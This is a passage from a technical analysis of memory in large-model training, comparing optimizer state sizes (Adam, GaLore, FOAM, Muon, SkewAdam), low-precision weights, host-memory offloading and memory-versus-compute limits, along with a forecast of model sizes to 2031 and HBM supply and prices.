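The saving is smaller when activations are included. Peak memory for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell 36 percent, from 175 to 113 GiB (188 to 121 GB). The optimizer's part of each step took 11.5 milliseconds instead of 12.5, and the model's score on a set of math problems was 75.0 percent compared with 75.1, a difference within the noise. The pretraining test used a model with only 124 million parameters, whose loss was 3.265 with FlashOptim and 3.263 with ordinary AdamW.

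*FOAM* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary 8-bit Adam, which rounds without the square root, did slightly worse than full-precision Adam. With a 350-million-parameter model, 8-bit Adam reached a perplexity of 17.99 and full-precision Adam reached 17.33, a difference in loss of about 0.04.

### Low-rank and folded averages

GaLore shrinks Adam's averages by storing them only for the largest directions of the gradient. It finds these directions with a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives the size of each, called its singular value. It also stores a projection matrix that converts between the small and full sizes. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix with a quarter of the directions kept, GaLore stores 12.6 million numbers, while Adam stores 33.6 million. GaLore's full training state is then about 11 bytes per parameter.

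GaLore discards part of the gradient, which usually raises the loss. Wen and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 13.1 billion tokens and measured a perplexity of 15.66 with GaLore and 14.51 with Adam, a difference in loss of 0.08. *Monarch-Muon* (Miasnikov, Kabirov and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 0.05 for a 257-million-parameter model. Malik's own version of GaLore failed on the mixture-of-experts model, with a perplexity of 1,840, possibly because each expert's gradient comes from few tokens. Malik tried only one untuned configuration, so this result is weak evidence about GaLore in general.

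Wen and colleagues proposed FOAM, which instead "folds" the gradient by replacing each group of neighboring values with their mean. It keeps Adam's averages only for these means. If four neighboring gradients are 1, 3, 2 and 6, the averages record only their mean, 3. FOAM uses the differences from the mean (−2, 0, −1 and 3) in the current update and then discards them, so they take no lasting memory. Without these differences, all four weights would always receive the same update.

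Groups of four cut the averages to a quarter of their size, so the training state takes about 10 bytes per parameter. With the largest groups, FOAM eliminates up to 90 percent of the memory for the averages, but the training state still takes about 9 bytes per parameter because the weights, their full-precision copy and the gradients stay the same size.

FOAM also reached a lower loss than Adam in these experiments. With groups of four, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 13.13, and its loss was 0.10 lower than with Adam. The compression probably isn't the reason. FOAM used a different learning rate for the attention and feed-forward blocks than for the rest of the model, and when Adam was also given separate learning rates, the two performed about equally. That would still be useful, since FOAM needs much less memory.

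Wen and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four H100s with several optimizers, for 150,000 steps of about 131,000 tokens:

| Optimizer | Final perplexity | Tokens per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit Adam | 13.23 | 19,900 | 286 hours |
| GaLore | 13.69 | 20,900 | 342 hours |
| FOAM, groups of four | 11.13 | 21,000 | 270 hours |
| Muon | 13.19 | 16,000 | 350 hours |

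GaLore and FOAM process tokens at almost the same speed, but GaLore's run took 72 hours longer. At its listed speed, 150,000 steps should have taken about 261 hours. The extra time was probably spent recomputing the projection matrices, which GaLore does only occasionally.

### Muon

Adam adjusts each weight separately, whereas Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. A gradient matrix usually has a few large singular values and many small ones, so an ordinary update mostly changes the weights along the few directions with large values. Muon makes the update's singular values about equal, so that the weaker directions also contribute.

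*DeepSeek-V4* gives the algorithm that DeepSeek used. With G for the current gradient of a weight matrix W, each step begins by updating a single running total:

M ← 0.95 × M + G

The program then combines M with the latest gradient again, scales the result so that no singular value exceeds 1, and calls it X. It repeats the following calculation, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, several times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

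Finally, it shrinks W slightly (weight decay) and subtracts X times a step size.

The iteration changes the singular values without computing them. Each singular value s becomes as + bs³ + cs⁵, while the directions stay the same. For the first eight iterations, DeepSeek uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 and then 0.99, and one of 0.01 gets close to 1 after four iterations. With these constants the values keep moving between about 0.7 and 1.2, so DeepSeek does two more iterations with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. These take a value of 0.71 to 0.97 and then to 1.00. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which accelerators do quickly.

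Muon stores only M between steps, so the training state is 12 bytes per parameter, a quarter less than with Adam. Miasnikov and colleagues measured the effect on an H100 with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with both optimizers storing 16-bit averages. Optimizer memory was 27.6 GB with AdamW and 14.6 GB with Muon. Peak memory was 81.8 GB with AdamW and 68.9 GB with Muon, a 16 percent reduction.

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek kept AdamW for the embedding table, the last layer and a few small groups of parameters, and used Muon for the rest. Muon needs whole matrices, so DeepSeek assigned complete matrices to accelerators, balancing the load and putting at most five of the large shared matrices on each. Filling the remaining gaps in the layout took less than 10 percent extra memory.

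### Muon's savings in compute

Large developers have little reason to adopt Muon for its memory savings. In the example run's layout, the optimizer state takes only about 0.3 GB on each accelerator, and Muon would save 0.1 GB of that. *DeepSeek-V4* gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons for using Muon.

Muon first attracted attention in small speed contests. Its project page, *Muon optimizer*, reports that it improved the record time for training a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35. Moonshot then scaled Muon up by adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates for each group of parameters, as *MuonAll* (2025) describes. It used this version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites Moonshot's finding that Muon was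 about twice as efficient as Adam in compute-optimal pretraining.

Halving the compute needed to reach a given loss would matter far more to the example run than the memory. The run could reach the same loss with 6×10²⁵ FLOP, or in 45 days instead of 90. Or it could use its full compute budget and lower its excess loss from 0.061 to about 0.054.

Other measurements also favor Muon over AdamW when both train on the same number of tokens. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2, which is still early in training. *LoopTitan* (2026) compares the two on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training took 38.7 GPU hours with Muon and 38.9 with AdamW, and the test losses were 0.971 and 0.994 bits per byte, respectively. At four bytes per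 token, the difference is about 0.06 nats per token, the unit used elsewhere.

Muon can beat AdamW on equal data but lose to it on equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings for each optimizer, chose the best for each task, and ran five pairs of matched runs per task on one A100 accelerator. The tasks were two language models, with 18 and 34 million parameters, and two image classifiers. On equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 pairs, by an average of 4.8 and 7.0 percent for the language models. On equal time, AdamW's average validation loss over the run was 3.4 to 7.0 percent better than Muon's for both language models. Muon's updates took 56 to 63 percent of the training time for these models, while AdamW's took about 9 percent.

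The reason is mostly the small batch. For a square weight matrix, a Newton–Schulz iteration takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each unit of width, so five iterations take 30 × width. The forward and backward passes take 6 FLOP per parameter for each token in the batch. The ratio is therefore

Muon's arithmetic / training arithmetic ≈ 5 × width / tokens per batch

Muon's arithmetic comes to 47 percent of the training arithmetic for the larger language model in the benchmark, which had a width of 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much wider, but its batches reached 94.4 million tokens. Each expert processes 6/384 of those, or about 1.5 million. With DeepSeek's ten iterations and its 7,168 by 3,072 expert matrices, Muon's share is about 2 percent if no accelerators duplicate the work. This is close to the *Dion3* estimate for Kimi K2. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying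 their benchmark's time results to larger models or faster implementations.

Muon may be even more useful at very large batch sizes, which a run needs in order to use many replicas. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion total and 8 billion active parameters. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, Muon stayed stable and reached the same quality per token, while AdamW got worse. Mixture-of-experts models make such large batches easier to use, because each expert processes only a small share of the batch and the attention layers are the only large part that has to handle all of it.

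Khona and colleagues also tested SOAP, an optimizer that keeps Adam's two averages, two matrices that record how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together, and two more matrices derived from those. For a square weight matrix, SOAP stores six numbers per parameter, compared with two for Adam and one for Muon. An improved version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon. A developer whose optimizer state is divided among many replicas, so that each holds little of it, might reasonably accept the extra memory for a slightly lower loss.

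### Tiered states for mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, nearly all of the optimizer state belongs to the experts, and each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. In Malik's model, the experts hold 95 percent of the parameters, and each token goes to 2 of 128 experts. AdamW's moving averages take 50.6 GB and the weights take 12.6 GB, counting a GB as 2³⁰ bytes.

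Malik's optimizer, SkewAdam, keeps a different amount of state for each part of the model:

| Part of the model | Share of parameters | State |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, embeddings and dense layers | 5% | Average of the gradient, plus row and column averages |
| Experts | 95% | Row and column averages only |
| Router, which chooses the experts | Under 0.01% | Full average of the squared gradient |

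SkewAdam reduced the optimizer state to 1.29 GB and peak memory from 81.4 to 31.3 GB. It was also about 7 percent faster than AdamW and reached a final perplexity of 108.4, compared with 118.5 for the best AdamW setting. A version that kept the average of the gradient for every parameter used 25.3 GB of state and reached a perplexity of 108.3, so the tiers do not explain the improvement over AdamW. Storing this average for the experts took 24 GB and brought no measurable benefit.

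The test was very short, however. The model had only two layers, one of them with experts, and was trained on 82 million tokens, or about one token for every five active parameters. A perplexity of 108 corresponds to a loss of 4.7, compared with around 2 for a well-trained model. Malik notes that the experts' average of the gradient might matter in a longer run.

### Smaller weights

Training in 8-bit floating point (FP8) saves little memory. It halves the working weights, but runs like DeepSeek-V3 still keep a full-precision copy, so the training state falls only from 16 to about 15 bytes per parameter. The larger benefit is speed, since a run that could use all of an H100's extra speed in FP8 would in effect have twice the compute. Doubling the compute would lower the example run's loss by about 0.007, so FP8 would be worth using if its rounding errors added less than that.

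Removing the full-precision copy saves 4 bytes per parameter, but the program then needs another way to keep small updates. FlashOptim uses an extra byte for this. Another method is random rounding, which Malik used for all the optimizers in the comparison. With random rounding, a weight of 1 that should grow by 0.001 moves up to the next BF16 number, 1.0078, about 13 percent of the time and otherwise stays the same, so many small updates have the right effect on average.

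Low precision can also cause problems that are easy to miss. In Malik's runs, weight decay would have changed the weights by only about 0.0015 percent per step, and the program applied it separately from the randomly rounded update. Rounding erased every decay step, so all of the runs effectively trained without weight decay.

Some developers reduce weights to 4 bits, mainly to make the finished model smaller and cheaper to run. During post-training, the stages after pretraining, DeepSeek trained the expert weights of DeepSeek-V4 to tolerate rounding to 4 bits. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, current hardware multiplies 4-bit by 8-bit numbers at the same peak speed as two 8-bit numbers, so the gain for now is in memory. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take 0.5 TB.

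A developer can also train fewer weights. Miasnikov and colleagues replace each large weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are zero except for blocks along the diagonal, and shuffle the numbers between the two multiplications. With four blocks, a square matrix needs half as many weights. The gradients and optimizer state shrink in the same proportion, and Muon has smaller matrices to process. For the 6.9-billion-parameter design, peak memory fell from 68.9 GB with ordinary Muon to 52.9 GB, and a training step took 1.6 seconds instead of 3.0.

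The loss was higher with four blocks, though, at 2.75 compared with 2.65 for ordinary Muon in a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion parameters. The version with two blocks had a loss of 2.68, the same as ordinary AdamW, and a quarter fewer parameters. The memory and speed figures come from the four-block version, so no version in the paper has both the large savings and the matching loss.

### Moving the state to ordinary memory

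The host computer has far more memory than its accelerators, and Yuan and colleagues put the price of host memory at roughly 5 to 12 dollars per GB, compared with about 20 dollars for accelerator memory. Their system, MegaTrain, keeps the weights, gradients and Adam's averages in host memory. The accelerator holds only the layer it is working on, the next layer's weights and some activations.

In the forward pass, MegaTrain copies one layer's weights to the accelerator, runs the layer and deletes the copy. In the backward pass, it copies the weights again to recompute activations and a third time to calculate the gradients, which it sends back to the host. The host's processor then runs Adam. Adam does little arithmetic for each byte it reads, so moving its averages to the accelerator and back would take longer than the calculation.

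The copying takes the same time however many tokens are in the batch, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when the batch is large. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model took 27 seconds to process about 163,000 tokens. Its weights take up 15 GB, and copying them three times over an ordinary link at 26 GB per second would take less than 2 seconds. MegaTrain also copies the next layer's weights while the accelerator works on the current layer. Without this overlap, speed fell by 31 percent.

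On a GH200, an accelerator with an unusually fast link to 480 GB of host memory, MegaTrain sustained 2.84×10¹⁴ FLOP per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and more than 2.5×10¹⁴ with a 32-billion-parameter one. Both rates are about a third lower than the example run assumes for each accelerator. At 14 billion parameters, MegaTrain was 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 with its state in host memory, and both reached the same accuracy. In another test, a system based on FSDP was faster than MegaTrain on the narrowest model (5.0×10¹⁴ compared with 4.1×10¹⁴), but it ran out of memory on wide models that MegaTrain could still train.

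The largest model MegaTrain trained on one accelerator had 120 billion parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, its state took up 1.44 TB of the host's 1.5 TB of memory, so the limit was now the host's memory rather than the accelerator's. Yuan and colleagues intend the system for fine-tuning, which uses relatively few tokens. Pretraining a dense model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than 200 years on one accelerator at 2.5×10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

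### Judging a claimed saving

The percentage of memory that Muon saves over Adam depends on which memory a paper counts. Muon saves 50 percent of the memory taken by Adam's averages, 25 percent of the training state, and 16 percent of the peak memory that Miasnikov and colleagues measured. In NVIDIA's measurement of DeepSeek-V3, where activations took most of the memory, switching from Adam to Muon would have saved about 11 GB per accelerator, or 5 percent. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* puts the saving for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14 GB in 32-bit numbers, but 7 billion 32-bit numbers take 28 GB, and 14 GB matches 16-bit numbers.

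The two methods should reach the same loss on the same number of tokens, with equal tuning effort. A better learning rate lowered the perplexity of Malik's AdamW baseline from 126.8 to 118.5, which almost halved SkewAdam's lead. Tuning also matters for Muon. When Akhtar and colleagues picked one of the 23 candidate settings at random, the average validation loss over the run was 13.7 percent worse than with the best setting for Muon and 7.5 percent worse for AdamW.

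In a large run, making up for even a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute. FlashOptim's pretraining loss was 0.002 higher than AdamW's, about the size of the random variation between runs. If a real difference of 0.002 carried over to the example run, whose excess loss is 0.061, making up for it would take about 20 percent more compute. This test, on a 124-million-parameter model, cannot rule out an effect that small.

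Ranganath distinguishes progress per token, per step and per hour, and notes that these measures can give conflicting results. Time per step should therefore cover everything the optimizer does. Miasnikov and colleagues leave out the occasional recomputation of projections when they time GaLore and similar methods, but that recomputation probably added about 80 hours to Wen and colleagues' GaLore run. The batch size should also be close to the one the developer plans to use, since a small batch makes Muon look slow.

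The scale of the tests varies even more than the savings. The byte counts below assume a full-precision copy of the weights, except for FlashOptim, which uses 24-bit weights, and SkewAdam, which uses only 16-bit weights.

| Method | Bytes per parameter | Pretraining test: parameters | Pretraining test: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 12 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| GaLore, a quarter of the directions | 11 | 7 billion | 20 billion |
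| FOAM, groups of four | 10 | 7 billion | 20 billion |
| Adafactor, no average of the gradient | 8 | 6.8 billion | 82 million |
| FlashOptim | 7 | 124 million | Up to 10 billion |
| SkewAdam | 4 | 6.8 billion | 82 million |

Except for those trained with Muon, the large models in these tests trained on fewer than 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the example run. Short tests can miss problems that appear only late in training, when the learning rate is low and each update is so small compared with the weight it changes that rounding is most likely to erase it. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found 24-bit weights sufficient in their experiments but caution that even 32 bits are not guaranteed to be enough.

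## Working out whether memory or compute is the limit

Smaller optimizer states and shorter number formats help a developer most when memory is the limit. Many people assume it is, because models have grown much faster than the memory of a single accelerator. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, while NVIDIA's Rubin has only 3.6 times as much memory as its older A100 (288 GB versus 80 GB). Each generation of models therefore needs more accelerators than the last to hold its training state.

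Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, argue that extra memory never removes the limit for long. When accelerators gain memory, developers build larger models with longer contexts and stop using memory-saving techniques such as recomputing activations, until the memory is full again. They call this a "memory-Parkinson" dynamic, after Parkinson's law that work expands to fill the time available.

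Much of the argument that memory is the limit concerns serving, when a finished model generates text for users. For every new token, the accelerator reads the weights and the key-value cache but does little arithmetic on them, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. In training, the accelerator processes thousands of tokens each time it reads a weight, so memory capacity matters more than bandwidth. But developers who train larger models usually have larger compute budgets and therefore more accelerators, so the fair comparison is between the model and the memory of the whole cluster.

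### The state's share of a cluster's memory

Let b be the bytes of training state per parameter, s the sustained speed of one accelerator, t the length of the run and M the memory of one accelerator. A run with compute C needs C/(s × t) accelerators, which together have M × C/(s × t) bytes of memory. The training state takes b × N bytes, so its share of the memory is

share = b × N × s × t / (C × M)

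The example run's 38,600 accelerators have about 3.1 PB of memory (3,100 TB). The training state takes 16 TB, or 0.5 percent.

For a fixed run length, total memory grows in proportion to compute C, while the state grows in proportion to the parameter count N. Under the Chinchilla law, C grows as N², so the state's share of memory falls as 1/N. Under Kaplan's rule, N grows as C^0.73, so the share falls more slowly, as C^−0.27. If compute grows a hundredfold, the share falls to 10 percent of its former value under Chinchilla and 29 percent under Kaplan.

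Substituting C = 6ND gives a simpler formula:

share = b × s × t / (6 × D × M)

The share of memory that the state fills doesn't depend on N, because doubling a dense model's size at a fixed number of tokens doubles both the state and the number of accelerators. With 16 bytes per parameter and the same type of accelerator and 90-day duration as the example run, the share is about 104 billion divided by the number of training tokens. The state alone would therefore exceed the memory only in a dense run with fewer than about 104 billion training tokens, and the example run has nearly 200 times that many.

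This is a rough calculation, not a published result, and it leaves out activations and the extra copies of the weights and gradients. In the layout with 150 replicas, each accelerator holds 15.6 GB of weights and gradients and 0.3 GB of optimizer state, about a fifth of its 80 GB. With 32 pipeline stages, first-stage accelerators may have to keep activations for 32 micro-batches until the gradients come back. If each micro-batch is one sequence of 2,048 tokens and the program does not store the attention tables, these activations take about 29 GB per accelerator. The total is about 44 GB, which leaves room for buffers and fragmentation.

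The run therefore fits when each replica spans 256 accelerators. Accelerators with more memory would reduce the traffic within a replica, but they would not make a much larger model worthwhile, because the cluster could not train it on enough tokens in 90 days.

### Small clusters and short runs

Eight accelerators have 640 GB of memory, enough for the training state of a model with 40 billion parameters. Training that model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.9×10²³ FLOP, or about 694 days on the same eight accelerators. In 90 days they can train a model with only 14 billion parameters, whose state takes up 36 percent of the memory. The table gives both limits for clusters of different sizes.

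| Accelerators | Largest model whose state fits | Largest model for 90 days at 20 tokens per parameter | State's share of memory for the 90-day model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 5.1 billion | 102% |
| 8 | 40 billion | 14 billion | 36% |
| 64 | 320 billion | 41 billion | 13% |
| 1,024 | 5.1 trillion | 163 billion | 3% |
| 38,600 | 193 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.5% |

The memory and compute limits are equal at one accelerator if only the state takes up memory. If activations and buffers take twice as much memory as the state, the limits are equal at about nine accelerators. Memory can therefore prevent a compute-optimal run on one machine, but it is unlikely to prevent one on hundreds of accelerators.

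Fine-tuning is different because it uses few tokens. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes 4.2×10²⁰ FLOP, which one accelerator could do in 12 days. But the training state takes 1.1 TB, so the developer needs at least 14 accelerators, and with 14 the job takes less than a day. The developer rents accelerators for their memory and gets more compute than the job needs. Memory is therefore the main limit for people who mostly fine-tune models on a few accelerators.

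### Very sparse models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the share is the sparsity times 104 billion, divided by the number of tokens. The table applies this formula to three recent models, as if each had trained for 90 days on the example run's accelerators with 16 bytes of state per parameter.

| Run | Sparsity | Tokens | Accelerators | Combined memory | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
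| Example run | 1 | 20 trillion | 38,600 | 3,100 TB | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 32 trillion | 800 | 64 TB | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 33 trillion | 3,100 | 250 TB | 10% |
| Trinity Large | 31 | 17 trillion | 430 | 34 TB | 19% |

Trinity Large comes closest to the memory limit, because it is very sparse and trained on about half as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. If activations made up two thirds of the memory in use, as in NVIDIA's measurement of DeepSeek-V3, Trinity Large would fill more than half of its accelerators' memory. A developer might then have to use recomputation or an optimizer that uses less memory. Even so, none of these runs would need more accelerators to hold the state than to do the arithmetic.

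Memory is the limit when a sparse model trains on few tokens. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes training a model with 119 billion parameters on a single machine with eight B200 or B300 accelerators. Each token uses 5.9 billion of the parameters, a sparsity of 20. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state would take 1.9 TB. That is more than the memory of eight B200s, which is about 1.5 TB. Eight B300s have 2.3 TB, which would leave little room for anything else.

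Shravan avoided most of this state by storing the experts' weights in 8 bits, keeping them fixed, and training an adapter for each weight matrix. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product the model adds to the fixed weights. An expert's 4,096 by 1,024 matrix has 4.2 million weights, but its adapter has only 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. With adapters, Adam's averages for the experts took about 18 GB instead of 800 GB.

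The layers were also reversible, so the program could recompute each layer's input from its output during the backward pass instead of storing it. This saves memory but takes extra arithmetic. Shravan tested the method on an earlier 2-billion-parameter model with sequences of 4,096 tokens. On eight 40 GB accelerators, the ordinary version fitted batches of at most 8 sequences, while the reversible version fitted 32. On 80 GB accelerators, the ordinary version also fitted 32 and ran faster, so Shravan used it for the final 2-billion-parameter model.

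The large model's pretraining lasted 3,009 steps of 64 sequences with 8,192 tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The forward and backward passes require about 5.6×10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight accelerators at the example run's speed would finish in about five hours. A run this short made sense because the model started from the weights of a trained 9-billion-parameter model. Training on 1,640 tokens per active parameter, the median in Huang's survey, would take the same accelerators about 3.4 years, so compute would limit a full pretraining run on this machine.

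The adapters probably reduced the model's quality, but we can't tell by how much from Shravan's evidence. Each adapter can change a weight matrix in only 16 directions, while in the 9-billion-parameter model, capturing 90 percent of an expert matrix took about 74 percent of its directions. Shravan tried merging the adapters into the weights every few steps and starting new ones, which had worked on models below 1 billion parameters, but with the large model, training diverged and had to be restarted. The pretraining run ended with a training loss of about 2.40, compared with 2.05 for the 9-billion-parameter model, but the two trained on different mixtures of text.

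### Arithmetic per gigabyte

The state's share also depends on s/M, the arithmetic an accelerator does per second for each gigabyte of its memory. When this ratio rises, a developer needs fewer accelerators for the same compute, and the cluster has less total memory.

| Accelerator | Memory | Peak speed, BF16 (FLOP/s) | Peak speed, FP8 (FLOP/s) | BF16 speed per GB | FP8 speed per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
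| A100 | 80 GB | 0.31×10¹⁵ | – | 4×10¹² | – |
| H100 | 80 GB | 0.99×10¹⁵ | 1.98×10¹⁵ | 12×10¹² | 25×10¹² |
| GB200 | 192 GB | 2.5×10¹⁵ | 5×10¹⁵ | 13×10¹² | 26×10¹² |
| GB300 | 288 GB | 2.5×10¹⁵ | 5×10¹⁵ | 9×10¹² | 17×10¹² |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 4×10¹⁵ | 17.5×10¹⁵ | 14×10¹² | 61×10¹² |

In BF16, the ratio of compute speed to memory capacity tripled from the A100 to the H100 and has barely changed since. In FP8, it rose about 2.5-fold from the H100 to Rubin. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's FP8 speed at about 3.5 times that of the GB200. The market research firm TrendForce, in DRAMeXchange's *Weekly Research*, expected Rubin's memory capacity to stay about the same as in the previous generation.

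If Rubin sustained 40 percent of its FP8 peak, the example run would need about 2,200 accelerators. The training state would take up 2.5 percent of their combined 635 TB of memory, instead of 0.5 percent. The state alone would exceed the memory for runs of fewer than about 500 billion tokens, up from about 104 billion. Memory therefore becomes a tighter limit as chips improve, but a frontier run is still far from reaching it.

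The next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, may have an even higher ratio. Patel and colleagues expected it to have 1,024 GB of memory, but DRAMeXchange later expected 384 GB. Part of the reduction comes from a smaller chip, since NVIDIA reportedly replaced a design that had four compute dies with one that has two (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions test versions with as little as 192 GB. At Rubin's speed, accelerators with 192 GB would raise the state's share in the example run to 3.8 percent.

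### A forecast of model sizes to 2031

A forecast posted online in 2026 compares two limits on model size for each year from 2023 to 2031. One is the largest model that hardware can serve to users at a reasonable speed, and the other is the best model that developers have enough compute to pretrain.

The serving limit comes from the time an accelerator needs to read all of its memory, T, which is 24 milliseconds for the GB200 and 13 for Rubin. The forecast assumes that weights fill half the memory and the key-value cache fills the other half. A model too big for one rack of accelerators runs on several racks in sequence. For each pass, every rack has to read all of its weights, which takes T/2, but only the part of the cache that belongs to the users it is currently serving. With R racks, a pass takes

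(R + 1) × T/2

The forecast allows 37.5 milliseconds per pass, which gives each user 80 tokens per second if the model produces three tokens at a time. Within that limit, the model can span at most two GB200 racks or four Rubin racks. A rack of 72 Rubin accelerators has 20.7 TB of memory. If half of that stores 4-bit weights, one rack holds 20.7 trillion parameters and four hold about 83 trillion.

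To calculate the compute limit, the forecast assumes three months of pretraining in FP8 at 40 percent utilization, on clusters that use 300 megawatts for a 2026 model, 1 gigawatt for a 2027 model and 3 gigawatts for a 2028 model. It takes the best number of tokens per active parameter to be 120 at a sparsity of 8 and 240 at a sparsity of 30. It also assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion unique tokens. When a run needs more, they make up half of the shortfall (on a logarithmic scale) by repeating text and half by training a larger model.

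| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Serving limit (total parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2×10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6×10²⁶ | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6×10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2×10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
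| 2029 | 8×10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2×10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | At least 2,900 trillion |

In 2024, the best model for the available compute was more than three times the size that could be served at the target speed, so memory was the limit. Between 2025 and 2027, models with a sparsity of 8 fit, but in 2027 a model with a sparsity of 30 would need about 96 trillion parameters, above the serving limit of 83 trillion. From 2028, models with a sparsity of 30 fit easily, and pretraining compute becomes the limit.

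The forecast does not include training memory, but the formula for the state's share of memory gives an estimate. The 2028 model's training state would be about 3.8 PB, and a 3-gigawatt cluster of GB200s would have about 230 PB of memory. The state would therefore take up less than 2 percent of the cluster's memory, even at a sparsity of 30.

The forecast of 442 trillion for 2028 depends heavily on developers serving models on Kyber, a much larger rack that NVIDIA designed for Rubin Ultra and that does not exist yet. Kyber has reportedly been delayed to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). The forecast allows a year after a system's launch for developers to install enough of it, so the limit in 2028 could still be Rubin's 83 trillion. Serving memory would then be a limit again, because a model with 7.9 trillion active parameters would have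 to keep its sparsity to about 10.

Reducing the memory per accelerator would matter less than the Kyber delay. An accelerator with a third less memory but the same bandwidth can read all of its memory in two thirds of the time, so a model could run on seven racks in sequence instead of four. By the forecast's formula, the serving limit would rise slightly, to about 500 trillion. This estimate is optimistic because the formula ignores delays between racks, but it shows that the serving limit depends mainly on bandwidth.

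The compute figures may also be too high. The forecast gives a 2026 model 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. With 10²⁶ FLOP and a sparsity of 8, the same method gives about 370 billion active and 3 trillion total parameters. That is far below the serving limit, so a lower compute figure makes it more likely that compute was already the limit in 2026.

One commenter recommended the Farseer formula, under which models would have fewer active parameters and need even more text. The forecaster replied that Farseer rests on experiments up to about 3×10²¹ FLOP and that a stable ratio is the more natural assumption. The commenter answered that the Chinchilla formula's errors on Farseer's data follow a clear pattern. That is a good reason to doubt the Chinchilla formula, but it does not show that Farseer is right at 10²⁸ FLOP. The commenter also pointed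 out that a token of code lowers the loss less than a token of ordinary text, so counting tokens may overstate the supply of data.

Another disagreement was about sparsity. The forecaster cited experiments in which a sparsity of 30 was worth six times as much compute as a dense model but needed six times as many tokens per active parameter, so much of the benefit may disappear when text is scarce. A commenter added that with unlimited data, a sufficiently sparse model is a giant lookup table, so the trend at very high sparsity may be a poor guide to real models. The forecaster accepted that developers could raise the serving limit by spreading a model's experts over more racks than the method allows, but doubted that this would be fast enough.

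The forecaster thinks the jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters overstates the improvement, because pretraining compute rises only 15-fold between the two models. The cost of reading a token depends on the active parameters, which rise sixfold, but the forecaster expects that cost to rise only about 3.3-fold on cheaper hardware.

### The supply and price of memory

Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Making HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as making the same amount of ordinary memory, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). Patel and colleagues explain that one reason is the space taken up by the vertical connections through each chip. SK Hynix's ordinary memory stored 85 percent more data per square millimeter than its HBM3. Stacking also wastes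 chips. If each bonding step succeeds 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of 8-chip stacks and 89 percent of 12-chip stacks survive.

Memory is in short supply and will probably stay so through 2027. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments will grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 but still fall short of demand. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that memory makers had finished much of their negotiations over 2027 capacity by August 2026. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company profits from high prices, so its forecast deserves more caution than TrendForce's.

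According to Sean, TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027. At those prices, the 288 GB on a Rubin accelerator would cost about $3,800 in 2026 and $8,500 in 2027. HBM4, the newer kind that Rubin uses, costs more than the average, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027.

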